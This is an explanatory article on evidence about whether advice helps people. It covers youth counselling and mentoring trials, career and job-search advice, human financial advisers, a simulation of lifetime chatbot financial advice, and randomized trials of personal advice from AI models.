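The criminologist Joan McCord traced the participants in the late 1970s, about 30 years after the programme ended. Her son and her research assistant, who helped with the search, told Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that the men remembered their counsellors with great affection. Some said they would have gone to prison without them. According to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), about two-thirds of the treated men felt the project had improved their lives.

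*A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978), however, reported that the treated men had done worse than the other men on measures of crime, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction. McCord at first thought she had made a mistake and started the analysis again. In a later analysis, *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, 42% of the treated men and 32% of the others had an undesirable outcome, defined as a conviction for a serious crime, death before the age of 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression.

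| Follow-up | Age of participants | Outcome | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 14 to 22 | Had appeared in court | 30% | 28% |
| 1956 | 22 to 30 | Convicted of a serious crime | 42% | 38% |
| 1975–79 | 45 to 53 at the end | Undesirable outcome, as defined above | 42% | 32% |
| 2016–18 | 84 to 92 at the end | Known to have died | 91% | 85% |

(The 1948 figures cover the original 325 pairs.)

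Even after 30 years of seeing how their lives turned out, many of these men credited the programme with a benefit that does not appear in the comparison. Like people judging whether they regret a decision, they could compare their lives only with ones they imagined.

Their memories still matter. Years of outings and attention from a kind adult may have made their childhoods happier, however their later lives went, but nobody measured that.

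### Why might counselling have done harm?

One possible explanation, McCord proposed, is that the counsellors may have led the boys to expect more support and success than they later found, leaving them disappointed as adults. If so, some of the difference in job satisfaction could reflect higher standards rather than worse jobs. But higher standards cannot explain why the treated men also had less prestigious occupations.

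McCord later favoured another explanation, that the summer camps had caused the harm. She found that it was concentrated among the boys who had been to camp. Boys there may have bragged to each other about breaking rules and won approval for it, which Gottfredson (2010) describes as "deviancy training".

This finding is weaker than it looks, because counsellors chose which boys went to camp. A treated boy and his match were similar in 1939, but a counsellor who had known the treated boy for three years could see how he was developing, and may have sent him to camp because he was already getting into trouble. Camp would also need a large effect to explain the whole 10-point gap in undesirable outcomes. Almost half of the treated boys went, so camp would have to have raised the rate among those who went by more than 20 points.

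McCord's son also recalls that boys who spent longer in the programme did worse. This could mean that more counselling did more damage, but the coin toss did not decide how long a boy stayed. Counsellors may have kept visiting the families with the most problems.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

For reasons Welsh and colleagues could not establish, McCord's 1978 analysis compared the groups as a whole instead of comparing each man with his match. The absence of the 26 men she had not yet found could therefore have biased the result. She had found 14 of them by her 1981 analysis, which did use the pairs, so the criticism applies mainly to the 1978 analysis.

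Her finding on crime has a different weakness. Only among men who had committed at least one crime were the treated men more likely to have committed two or more. The programme could have affected who belonged to that group, so the coin toss no longer guarantees that the treated and untreated men in it are comparable. For example, a man who committed one crime because of the programme, and would otherwise have committed none, would lower the treated group's share of repeat offenders.

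The two groups were also not perfectly balanced at the start. Welsh and colleagues report no statistically significant differences, but they cite Gottfredson's observation that small differences favoured the untreated boys on 19 of 20 variables. For example, fathers were absent from 31% of the treated boys' homes and 23% of the untreated boys' homes, though fewer of the treated boys had an unemployed father. A slightly worse start could explain part of the later gap, but probably not all of it.

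Chance could explain some of the rest. If we ignore the matching, the 10-point difference between the two groups of about 250 men has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18 points. McCord also examined many outcomes. The trial was originally meant to reduce delinquency, and the first two follow-ups had found no clear effect on it.

The evidence that the programme failed to improve the men's lives is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it damaged them. Even the lack of benefit would have surprised Cabot and most of the men.

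### Deaths over 72 years

Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*, re-examined the finding on early death. They used death records, obituaries and genealogy websites to trace 488 of the 506 men, of whom 446 had died. They detected no difference between the groups in how many had died, when, or from what kind of cause, and concluded that the harm seen in middle age had not persisted.

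That conclusion may be too reassuring. Almost nine in ten participants had died, so comparing when they died shows more about survival than comparing how many died. At any given age, the treated men's death rate was an estimated 18% higher than the other men's, with a 95% interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. The median age at death was 69 in the treated group and 70 in the other.

The study also compared the men in pairs. In 23 pairs only the treated man had died, and in 13 only his match had. If the programme made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. Eighteen treated men and 14 untreated men died before they were 40, but these numbers are too small to show whether the programme did considerable harm, did considerable good or had no effect.

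The raw gap in the table, 91% against 85%, is less worrying than it appears because the researchers could not trace 13 of the untreated men and five of the treated men. If all 18 had died, the shares would be 93% and 90%.

### Big Brothers Big Sisters

Big Brothers Big Sisters of America is a charity that pairs young people with adult volunteers. In a trial that began in 1991, researchers randomly chose which of 1,138 disadvantaged young applicants would be eligible for a mentor. Decades later, Bell and Petkova (2023), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Mentors*, linked the participants to administrative records, so they didn't have to rely on what people remembered or were willing to report.

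Social Programs That Work's *Big Brothers Big Sisters Evidence Summary* gives the results 21 to 23 years after the lottery, when participants were in their early thirties.

| | Eligible for a mentor | Not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Had enrolled in college | 61% | 51% |
| Had been married | 43% | 37% |
| Had become a parent as a teenager | 26% | 31% |

Only the difference in college enrolment is statistically significant by the usual standard. The other two are suggestive. The study found no significant effect on imprisonment, receipt of government benefits, or employment and earnings between the ages of 25 and 30.

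It is not surprising that the rise in college enrolment had no visible effect on earnings. Suppose going to college raises a person's earnings by 30%. If mentoring sends an extra 10 people in every 100 to college, average earnings across the whole group rise by only about

0.10 × 30% = 3%

A study of this size could easily miss a 3% difference, because earnings vary so much from person to person. An earlier draft by Bell and Petkova, *Long-Term Impacts of Mentoring for Disadvantaged Youth* (2023), describes its earnings estimates as imprecise.

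Big Brothers Big Sisters of America presents the results more confidently. Its *Briefing on the Impact of Mentoring* (2025) claims that participants earned 15% more between the ages of 20 and 25. Higher college enrolment cannot explain much of this. Enrolment rose by 10 percentage points, from 51% to 61%, so if it were the only cause, each additional student would have to earn 150% more, at an age when many students earn little. Mentoring might have raised earnings in some other way, but then the lack of a significant gain between 25 and 30 is odd. The briefing also says that mentored young people were 20% more likely to enrol in college, which is the same 10-point rise expressed as a proportion of 51%.

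*The Youth Relationships Study* (2025), a newer trial of the charity's mentoring, set out to measure delinquency, crime and the factors that make them more or less likely. Arnold Ventures' *The Results Are In* reports that young people assigned to a mentor had significantly lower rates of delinquency and substance use after four years. The boys in Massachusetts had shown no such benefit three years after their programme ended.

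These programmes differ in too many ways for a comparison to explain their results. Cabot's counsellors were paid, worked with boys referred by others, and sent many of them to camp together. Big Brothers Big Sisters uses volunteers and takes young people who apply. The two trials were also fifty years apart, and going to college became far more common in that time.

The later trial's good results were also measured at a younger age. The outcomes McCord reported in Massachusetts were for men in their forties, and the groups had been hard to tell apart at 22 to 30. The people in the 1991 trial are only now reaching their late forties. They seem unlikely to follow the same pattern, since they had already made some gains by their thirties, but Bell and Petkova's results cannot rule it out.

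Mentoring may also help some young people much more than others. In Germany, Resnjanskij and colleagues tested mentoring by university students for pupils in lower-track secondary schools. The programme improved the career prospects of the most disadvantaged pupils, but not those of better-off pupils. The pupils had not yet begun their careers, so the study used a proxy that combined school grades, social skills and attitudes to work.

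### Feeling decided about a career

A career counsellor usually has much less time with a client than a mentor does, perhaps a few sessions. Research on career counselling mostly measures how confident and decided clients feel soon afterwards. Counsellors reasonably want both, because a client who cannot choose between nursing and teaching may apply for neither.

But people can become more certain about a career without choosing a better one. Suppose Priya, who is 18, rates her certainty about a career at 3 out of 10. A counsellor persuades her that pharmacy suits her, and her rating rises to 9. She qualifies, dislikes the work and leaves at 27. Owen sees a different counsellor, who points out that he has never spent a day in any of the workplaces he is considering. His rating falls from 6 to 4. He then spends a summer trying two of those workplaces and finds one he likes. A study that measured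 only certainty right after the sessions would conclude that Priya's counselling worked better than Owen's.

Being certain about a career choice is a doubtful proxy for having a good career, because counselling can change which career people choose as well as how certain they are. People who are certain at 18 may do well because they already know the work, perhaps from a parent, and a counsellor can make someone certain without giving them that knowledge.

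Longer follow-ups should measure employment, earnings, and how people feel about their work. Average job satisfaction can mislead in the same way as average happiness among couples who are still together, because only people with jobs can report it. If counselling helps some clients into jobs they find mediocre, the average falls although nobody's job has become worse. Researchers can avoid this by asking every client, employed or not, for a life evaluation.

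### When one person's job is another's rejection

When one applicant gets better job-search advice, it can reduce another's chance of getting the same post. Economists call this displacement, and it hardly arises with advice on, say, back surgery.

Suppose a town has 1,000 jobseekers and 400 vacancies. Employers will fill all 400 whatever happens. Advice on applications makes a jobseeker 1.2 times as likely to be hired as someone without it. If a share *p* of jobseekers get the advice, their chances of finding work are

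with advice: 0.4 × 1.2 / (1 + 0.2*p*)

without advice: 0.4 / (1 + 0.2*p*)

| Who gets the advice | In work, with advice | In work, without advice | In work, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 40% | 40% |
| One person | 48% | 40% | 40% |
| Half of jobseekers | 43.6% | 36.4% | 40% |
| Everyone | 40% | – | 40% |

The first person to get the advice gains 8 percentage points, but when everyone gets it, nobody gains and everyone has spent time polishing their applications.

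A trial that gave the advice to a random half of the town would find a benefit of 7.2 points. Even with sound randomization and a correct calculation, this estimate would be misleading, because the advice would leave some people in the other half without jobs they would otherwise have had. Their results would therefore not show what happens when nobody gets advice. Compared with a town where nobody was advised, the advised half would gain 3.6 points and the other half would lose 3.6.

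Researchers can detect whether helping some jobseekers harms others by randomizing twice, first the share of jobseekers in each area who are offered help, and then which jobseekers are offered it. Crépon and colleagues did this in a French trial of help with finding work for young, educated jobseekers. They found that the gains came partly at the expense of other jobseekers, who did worse in areas where many of their competitors had been offered help.

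Real job markets are less rigid than the one in the invented town. If good applicants are easier to find, employers may fill vacancies sooner or create new jobs. Displacement is likely to be worst when jobs are scarce, which is also when people most want advice.

The effect also depends on the advice. Belot, Kircher and Muller tested an online tool that suggested other occupations where people with a jobseeker's background often find work. The tool broadened people's searches and brought them more interviews, particularly if they had been looking narrowly. Such advice could reduce competition by moving people out of crowded occupations, but it can crowd other occupations if everyone gets the same suggestion. In Denmark, Altmann and colleagues found that online job-search advice helped when few jobseekers in an area received it, but the benefits shrank as more of them did.

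This matters more for a chatbot than for a careers office. If 10,000 people in one region ask the same model which occupation to try, and it recommends becoming a dental assistant to most of them, many will train for jobs that do not exist, even though the advice could have been right for any one of them alone. A trial with a few hundred users would be too small to affect the job market, so it would not reveal the problem.

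Career advice can help everyone who follows it without creating any jobs. Suppose Farah likes working alone with numbers and has a job in a call centre, while Tom likes being around people and works in payroll. If advice leads each of them to apply for the kind of job the other has, both may be happier in ten years. A study that measured only employment would find no effect.

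## Financial advice and the wealth it leaves people with

Advice about savings is easier to judge than advice about careers, because banks and fund managers record the results, which are all measured in money. Fund prices are also public, and one saver's purchases barely move them, so researchers can calculate what Ruth's pension would be worth if she had picked a different fund in the year she resigned. But they can't tell from prices whether she would have picked that fund without advice or left the money in her current account.

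### What a balance leaves out

Wealth is an incomplete measure of savings advice, partly because it ignores risk. Suppose 100 people each follow advice to put $20,000 into a different start-up. Ten end up with $500,000 and the other 90 with nothing. Another 100 people each follow advice to put $20,000 into an index fund, which holds shares in all the companies on a published list, and end up with $40,000. The start-up investors have $50,000 on average, so a study that compared averages would rank the start-up advice higher, even though 90% of the people who followed it lost their whole investment.

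A balance also doesn't measure how people lived while they built it up. A couple who keep all their savings in the bank may retire with less than their neighbours but worry less when share prices fall. Someone who never took a holiday may die richer than someone who did. Extra money may add little to later wellbeing, as it did for the Swedish lottery players.

### Mystery shoppers with set portfolios

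Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested human advisers by sending them trained shoppers who posed as clients. Some shoppers arrived with a mistake for the adviser to correct, such as wanting to buy whatever had recently done well or keeping their savings in their employer's shares. Others already had a diversified portfolio of low-cost index funds, the standard textbook recommendation. The shoppers made more than 250 visits in the Boston area and asked how to invest their retirement savings (Schoar, 2015, *Middle Class Economics Forum*).

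The advisers generally failed to correct the mistakes, and often encouraged shoppers to chase past returns. They also favoured actively managed funds, which charge more because managers pick the investments, even when the shopper's portfolio was already low-cost and well diversified. They strongly pushed active funds in half of the sessions and encouraged index funds in only 7.5%. When they mentioned fees, they usually played them down.

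Many advisers earn commission on the funds they sell, so these results seem to result from a conflict of interest. Schoar adds that advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client first, gave less biased advice than brokers without one. However, advisers were not randomly assigned to these roles, and people who dislike selling may choose the fiduciary role. An adviser who sincerely believed that skilled managers beat the market would also have recommended active funds.

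### Advisers who take their own advice

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, separated the two explanations by examining how advisers invested their own money. The records came from two Canadian firms and covered 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers between 1999 and 2013, according to an earlier version of the paper (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018).

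| Where the researchers looked | If advisers knew better | If advisers believed their own advice | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' own accounts | Cheap funds | The same costly funds as clients | Average yearly fund fees of 2.43%, against 2.36% for clients |
| Their accounts after leaving the industry | A switch to cheap funds | No change | Mostly no change |

After fees, advisers and clients both earned about 3 percentage points a year less than passive benchmarks of similar risk. Advisers went on buying expensive funds once they had no clients, which a wish to reassure clients would not explain. Linnainmaa and colleagues also found little sign that working on commission had shaped advisers' beliefs, because advisers' trading did not change systematically between the time before they entered the industry and the time they left.

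Mistaken belief therefore seems to explain most, though not all, of the bad advice at these two firms. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), reports that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. Other firms and countries may differ. A company that profits from expensive funds could hire people who believe in them, and the conflict of interest would then lie with the company rather than its advisers.

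Bad advice driven by commissions needs a different remedy from bad advice that advisers sincerely believe. Australia and the United Kingdom banned commissions in 2012 and 2013, which removes a reason to sell bad funds but doesn't correct advisers' mistaken belief that the funds are good. Germany made advisers explain how they were paid, and Schoar saw no noticeable effect. Clients can't protect themselves by looking for an honest adviser either, because an adviser who passes the obvious test of honesty, holding the same funds as the client, may still be wrong.

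### Thirty years of a 1-point fee

In 2015 the US Council of Economic Advisers concluded that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by 1 percentage point a year. *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief from ideas42, which worked on the mystery shopping, also puts the loss at 1% a year, or $17 billion across the United States. The Canadian results suggest that removing the conflict would recover less than this, because advisers with mistaken beliefs would still recommend costly funds.

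A loss of 1 point a year sounds small, but it compounds. A deposit *D* that earns a yearly return *r* for 30 years grows to

*D* × (1 + *r*)^30

The table applies this to a single deposit of $50,000, and also shows how much someone would have if they instead added $3,000 at the end of every year. The returns are invented.

| Where the money is | Yearly return | $50,000 once | $3,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
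| Index fund | 5% | $216,000 | $199,000 |
| The same, minus 1 point | 4% | $162,000 | $168,000 |
| The same, minus 3 points | 2% | $91,000 | $122,000 |
| Savings account | 1% | $67,000 | $104,000 |

The 1-point fee reduces the final balance by a quarter for the person who invested once and by 16% for the regular saver, who pays it for fewer years on most of the money. The Canadian clients lost 3 points a year for the years on record. At that rate, a single deposit would be worth less than half as much after three decades as it would have been in the index fund.

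### Do advisers get people to invest at all?

The best-known defence of advisers compares them with the savings account in the table. If a nervous saver would otherwise have left $50,000 in the bank, even the adviser who costs 3 points a year has made that person $24,000 richer. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) argue that clients who trust an adviser are more willing to take risks with their money. On this view, people pay partly for reassurance, and an adviser can be worth the fee without beating an index fund.

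The argument holds only if advisers bring in people who would not have invested alone and keep them calm afterwards. *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases* (Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues, 2017) gives some support for the second condition. It found that advisers at a large Swiss bank reduced some of their customers' bad habits. But they also made customers' share trades less profitable, and the better habits did not make up for this.

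By contrast, *Trading on Advice* (Hackethal, Inderst and Meyer, 2010) found that German bank customers who relied heavily on their advisers traded substantially more than other customers. If the advisers were calming people down, these customers should have traded less, although keen traders may also be the ones who seek the most advice.

To test the first part, researchers would need to offer advisers at random to people with money in the bank and none in the market. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) came closest, but its participants already invested. The researchers worked with a large German brokerage to offer free, unbiased advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. Only about 5% accepted, and those who did hardly followed it. *Good Financial Advice*, by Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, reports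 that the advice would have helped. It also reports that the customers who most needed advice were the least likely to accept it, and that those who accepted were more likely to be male, older, wealthier and financially sophisticated.

Low take-up and poor compliance multiply. Suppose one in five of the customers who accepted had followed the advice, and each had gained 2 percentage points a year. The intention-to-treat effect of the offer would be

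0.05 × 0.20 × 2 = 0.02 points a year

An evaluation based on the quality of the advice would have predicted a gain of 2 points, and one based on customers' returns would probably have found no effect.

### A lifetime of questions to a chatbot

Nobody has followed users of AI financial advice to retirement. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, instead simulated what would happen to people who did whatever a chatbot recommended for their whole adult lives. Their method works as follows:

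1. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They kept the messages of the 952 people who passed their checks.
2. They created 1,000 imaginary people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90.
3. For each imaginary person, every year, they drew the messages of a real respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the respondent's figures with the imaginary person's.
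4. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, answered in up to 200 words. A smaller model converted the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment.
5. A computer drew the year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, using patterns in American data. The imaginary person then asked again the next year, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

In one case, the imaginary person is 26, earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 saved. The message is borrowed from someone who struggles to justify spending and wants to go out more without using up their savings. The chatbot recommends an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. The second model converts this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for diversified share funds.

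Choukhmane and colleagues compared the simulated lives with what respondents said they did with their own money, and with the best possible choices according to life cycle theory. This is the standard economic account of how people should spread spending over their lives. A person in the model makes choices that maximise the expected value of

Σ β^*t* × *C*_*t*^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where *C*_*t* is spending in year *t* and the sum covers the years the person is alive. The discount factor β sets how much later years count, and is normally a little below 1. Risk aversion, γ, sets how much the person dislikes uncertain or uneven spending. With a γ of 5.3, an equal chance of spending $30,000 or $50,000 in a year is only as good as a certain $34,400, although the average is $40,000. The theory therefore allows for the risk that average wealth ignores.

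### Sound habits and too little spending

The chatbot did well on the broad principles. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and more than 20% in every age group had less than $10,000. Almost all the imaginary people invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. They reduced their proportion of shares after about age 45 and typically retired with over $1 million. Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, quotes de Silva's view that good advice from these models should not be taken for granted, because developers don't train them to give it.

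Most of the improvement depends on following the advice every year from age 22. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied a single round of advice to the respondents' actual finances, the share who owned any stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

The chatbot did worse after a job loss. Income fell by about half, and the chatbot recommended cutting spending by about as much, even for people with plenty of accessible savings. Someone who had been spending $48,000 a year would have to live on about $24,000. In the optimal plan, spending barely fell because people used the savings they had built up for such a year. The result was nearly the same when the researchers added information about savings to every message, so respondents' failure to mention their savings explains little of it.

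Retired people also spent too little by the theory's standard. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb, while withdrawals under the optimal plan were almost always larger. The chatbot mostly advised people on where to put new savings and rarely advised them to rebalance their existing investments. Suppose someone has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 30%. Shares now make up 66% of the total, and restoring the original 60% would mean selling about $7,200 of them.

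The researchers summarised the advice by estimating what preferences would lead someone to choose it freely. The best fit was an ordinary γ of 5.3 and an unusually high β of 1.034. Over 30 years, 1.034^30 is about 2.7, so a person with these preferences would value a given enjoyment at 60 nearly three times as much as at 30. Judging the advice only by wealth at retirement would make this excessive thrift look like a success.

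The advice deserves less criticism for two reasons. People who want to leave money to their children should spend less than the theory recommends, although respondents rarely mentioned this reason. A high target may also suit people who fall short of targets. Someone who saves half of what an adviser recommends will save 10% of income if told to save 20%.

A structured message written by the researchers corrected some of these faults. It gave the person's full finances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and asked for professional advice based on life cycle planning. With this message, β fell to 0.99 and spending dropped less after a job loss, but the chatbot still did not rebalance. When answering the respondents' own messages, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave advice similar to GPT-5.2's, with β at 1.032 and 1.054 respectively.

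### Who asks, and how much they end up with

The researchers then repeated the simulation using only messages from particular groups. Luck in jobs and markets was the same each time, so any differences came from the messages and the answers to them.

| Messages written by | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got a financial literacy question wrong, compared with people who got all five right | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Less in shares |
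| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice, compared with people who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Less saved |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Less in shares |

In a March 2026 version of the paper, Choukhmane and colleagues estimated the gaps at 4% to 5% at retirement. In the July version, which added GPT-5.6 Terra, the estimate was about 4% to 6% at age 60.

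The researchers tested why men and women got different advice by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. In one year's recommendations, the share of diversified stock funds was 1.50 percentage points lower for messages written by women and labelled female than for messages written by men and labelled male. Of this gap, 0.96 points came from what women wrote and 0.54 from the label alone. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* applies this two-thirds to one-third split to the gap in wealth, but the experiment measured only one year's recommendations and used explicit labels that real users seldom write.

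In any one conversation, chance affects the recommended share of stocks more than gender does. When the researchers sent the same message five times, the share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Over forty years of advice, a small difference in the same direction every year accumulates, while random differences tend to cancel out.

Less wealth does not necessarily mean a worse life. Women's messages led to lower average wealth because the chatbot recommended less risk, which may suit some of these women. The lower wealth of people new to AI comes from lower saving, but the chatbot tended to recommend too much saving, so they may have received the better plan.

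### What the simulation assumes

The simulated people consult the chatbot every year and follow its recommendations exactly. Choukhmane and colleagues state that they measure the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. Their estimate also differs from the effect of following that Levitt estimated with his coin, because he compared real people whose behaviour had changed. If chatbot users respond as the German brokerage customers did, the real effect on wealth will be a small fraction of the simulated one. They may respond better, since they asked for the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues cite early work by Moss and colleagues (2026), who found that investors using an AI-powered adviser did act on its recommendations, though those who intervened more got worse returns for the risk they took.

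The comparison with respondents' own finances also makes the chatbot's advice look better than it is, because the simulation leaves out expenses that real 50-year-olds may have paid, such as divorces, children's education or a parent's care. The comparison also doesn't show how people fare financially without AI, because 48% of the respondents had used it for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

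The simulation also depends on assumptions about what makes a financial plan good. The simulated people care only about how much they spend, so the simulation leaves out any worry about an unpaid mortgage or comfort from a cautious portfolio. They cannot buy houses or borrow, although "debt" was one of the most prominent words in the respondents' messages. The researchers also assumed that adding individual shares or cryptocurrency could never improve on a mixture of bonds and an index fund. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on investing, but it means the simulation cannot test whether index funds are the better choice. These assumptions would matter even more if a developer used simulated outcomes to train a chatbot.

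Conflicts of interest could also return. Choukhmane and colleagues found Vanguard's products in 7% of the chatbot's answers, while Vereckey reports that fewer than 0.4% of the messages mentioned the company. De Silva considers such recommendations reasonable, but he told Blumberg that developers may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products. Researchers checked the Canadian advisers' advice against their personal accounts, but they can't do this with a chatbot, which has no savings. They could instead send it the same messages before and after its developer signs a deal with a fund company, and count how often it names that company's funds.

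## Trials of personal advice from AI

Choukhmane and colleagues simulated savers who did whatever the chatbot recommended. Real people may ignore the advice, follow only part of it or regret asking for it. Researchers have begun to run randomized trials, lasting days or weeks, to test what people do with AI advice and how they feel afterwards.

### One conversation in nine versions

The most direct test is the UK AI Security Institute's trial. The results below come from the November 2025 version of the paper by Luettgau and colleagues, which covers 2,302 participants from a representative sample of the British public. A later version covers 6,474.

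Participants first answered questionnaires about their mood and wellbeing. They chose health, careers or relationships as a subject and answered some questions about their own situation. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In eight of the conditions, the chatbot discussed the subject the person had chosen. These eight were all the combinations of three choices about how to set up the chatbot:

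- Its instructions contained either minimal safety guidance or fuller guidance drawn from psychological therapies.
- It gave either concrete steps or general advice.
- It either could or could not see the person's demographic details and earlier answers.

In the ninth condition, people talked with the chatbot about their hobbies and interests. This was an active control, because 20 minutes of friendly attention might improve anyone's mood, whatever the subject. Comparing these conversations with those about personal problems shows what discussing a problem adds.

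The chatbot still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange in the hobby conversations, even though nobody had instructed it to give advice. For example, someone who mentioned gardening might have come away with a plan for the spring.

Participants repeated the questionnaires right after the conversation and again two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the second session, and dropout did not appear to differ between conditions, so attrition is unlikely to have distorted the results.

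### People followed advice on serious problems too

About three-quarters of people who got personal advice later said they had followed it, compared with about six in ten of the hobby group. People who discussed health were most likely to follow the advice (73%), ahead of those who discussed relationships (71%) and careers (65%).

Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between the stakes of a recommendation and whether people followed it. They used automatic graders to rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each recommendation was. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. But participants mostly raised fairly minor issues, so the trial provides little evidence about how readily people would resign or divorce on a chatbot's recommendation.

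The later version suggests that people's willingness to follow AI advice is not limited to GPT-4o. It also tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia (山下, 2026). Between 74.6% and 79.3% of people who discussed personal problems said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of those who discussed hobbies.

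### How people felt afterwards

The researchers combined the questionnaires into a single wellbeing score and measured how much each person's score had changed since before the conversation. The table compares these changes between groups. Each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true difference, according to the researchers' statistical model.

| Comparison | Straight after | Two to three weeks later |
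|---|---|---|
| Personal advice minus hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Followers minus non-followers, personal advice | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followers minus non-followers, hobbies | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Immediately after the conversation, people who had received personal advice had lower wellbeing than the hobby group. According to the paper's discussion section, the conversations temporarily boosted wellbeing, so the advice group seems to have had a smaller boost. The abstract describes the difference as a temporary reduction, which could be misread as meaning that the advice made people feel worse than before they asked. A smaller boost is unsurprising, since talking about a bad back or a failing relationship is probably less cheering than talking about gardening.

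By the follow-up, the gap had closed. The range for the later difference makes an average advantage of more than 0.04 over the hobby conversation unlikely. If the score has a standard deviation of about 1, as scores of this kind usually do, a gain of 0.04 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile.

An average effect of zero does not rule out harm to some people. Luettgau and colleagues looked for participants whose answers had crossed a standard cut-off for depression or anxiety, or whose symptoms had clearly worsened. About 6% to 8% of people had deteriorated in one of these ways, at similar rates in every condition. Without the hobby group for comparison, readers could easily have blamed the advice for all of these cases.

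### Did following the advice help?

People who followed personal advice had gained 0.11 more by the follow-up than people who did not. This correlation does not show that following the advice helped, because people already set on changing their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. People who like to please researchers may also say they followed the advice and feel well.

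The hobby group makes it possible to test some explanations. Suppose that following advice on a personal problem really raised wellbeing by 0.11, while following advice about a hobby did nothing. About 75.6% of the advice group followed their advice, so that group should have finished ahead by

0.756 × 0.11 ≈ 0.08

This lies outside the range in the table. Now suppose that following either kind of advice helps by as much as the table suggests. The expected difference between the groups is then

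0.756 × 0.11 − 0.595 × 0.17 ≈ −0.02

which is what the researchers found. But if following advice has no effect at all and cheerful people simply report it more often, the expected difference is 0, which also fits. (Both calculations assume that non-followers in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.) The trial therefore gives no reason to think that advice about personal problems is especially good for those who follow it. It can't show whether acting on any suggestion, even one about tomatoes, does people good.

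### Advice that draws on personal details

Of the three choices, only access to personal details clearly changed what people did. It raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05 (range 0.01 to 0.08) compared with advice that ignored those details.

Better compliance can't explain much of that gain. If personal details improved wellbeing only by getting more people to follow the advice, the effect of following would be

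0.05 / 0.041 ≈ 1.2

This is about eleven times the gap between followers and non-followers, and that gap is itself probably an overestimate. The details may instead have made the advice more suitable or the conversation more pleasant. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested three features on several outcomes and the bottom of the range is close to zero.

Even the personalised advice did no better than talking about hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was almost exactly zero (range −0.06 to 0.06). Luettgau and colleagues think that knowing more about a person probably offset some of the negative effect of discussing problems, rather than adding a benefit.

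### Harmful replies that nobody saw

The trial's chatbot was safer than an ordinary one because the system replaced any reply that the researchers' filter flagged as potentially harmful before the participant saw it. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (about 1%) would have received at least one such reply.

That count includes only replies that the filter flagged and the researchers then confirmed. The filter was 96% accurate at separating clearly safe examples from clearly harmful ones, but any harmful reply it missed would have reached the participant and not been counted. Fuller safety instructions did not detectably reduce the number of harmful replies.

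The rate may also be higher with other models. *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a page on the Japanese personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, reports that 0.33% of replies in the later version of the trial were potentially harmful, and that 73 of the 6,474 participants would have seen one. This account is second-hand. Both versions of the trial tested filtered advice, so their reassuring results on harm may not apply to a chatbot without a filter.

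### Five days of relationship advice

Most people who use chatbots return to them, and a single conversation can't show the effects of repeated advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the researchers analyzed data from 992 of them.

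The chatbot set the topic each day, such as drawing up a "blueprint" for a healthy relationship or thinking about one's boundaries with someone in one's life. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. The first was given no information about them, the second was given summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third was given a profile based on a long questionnaire they had completed before the trial.

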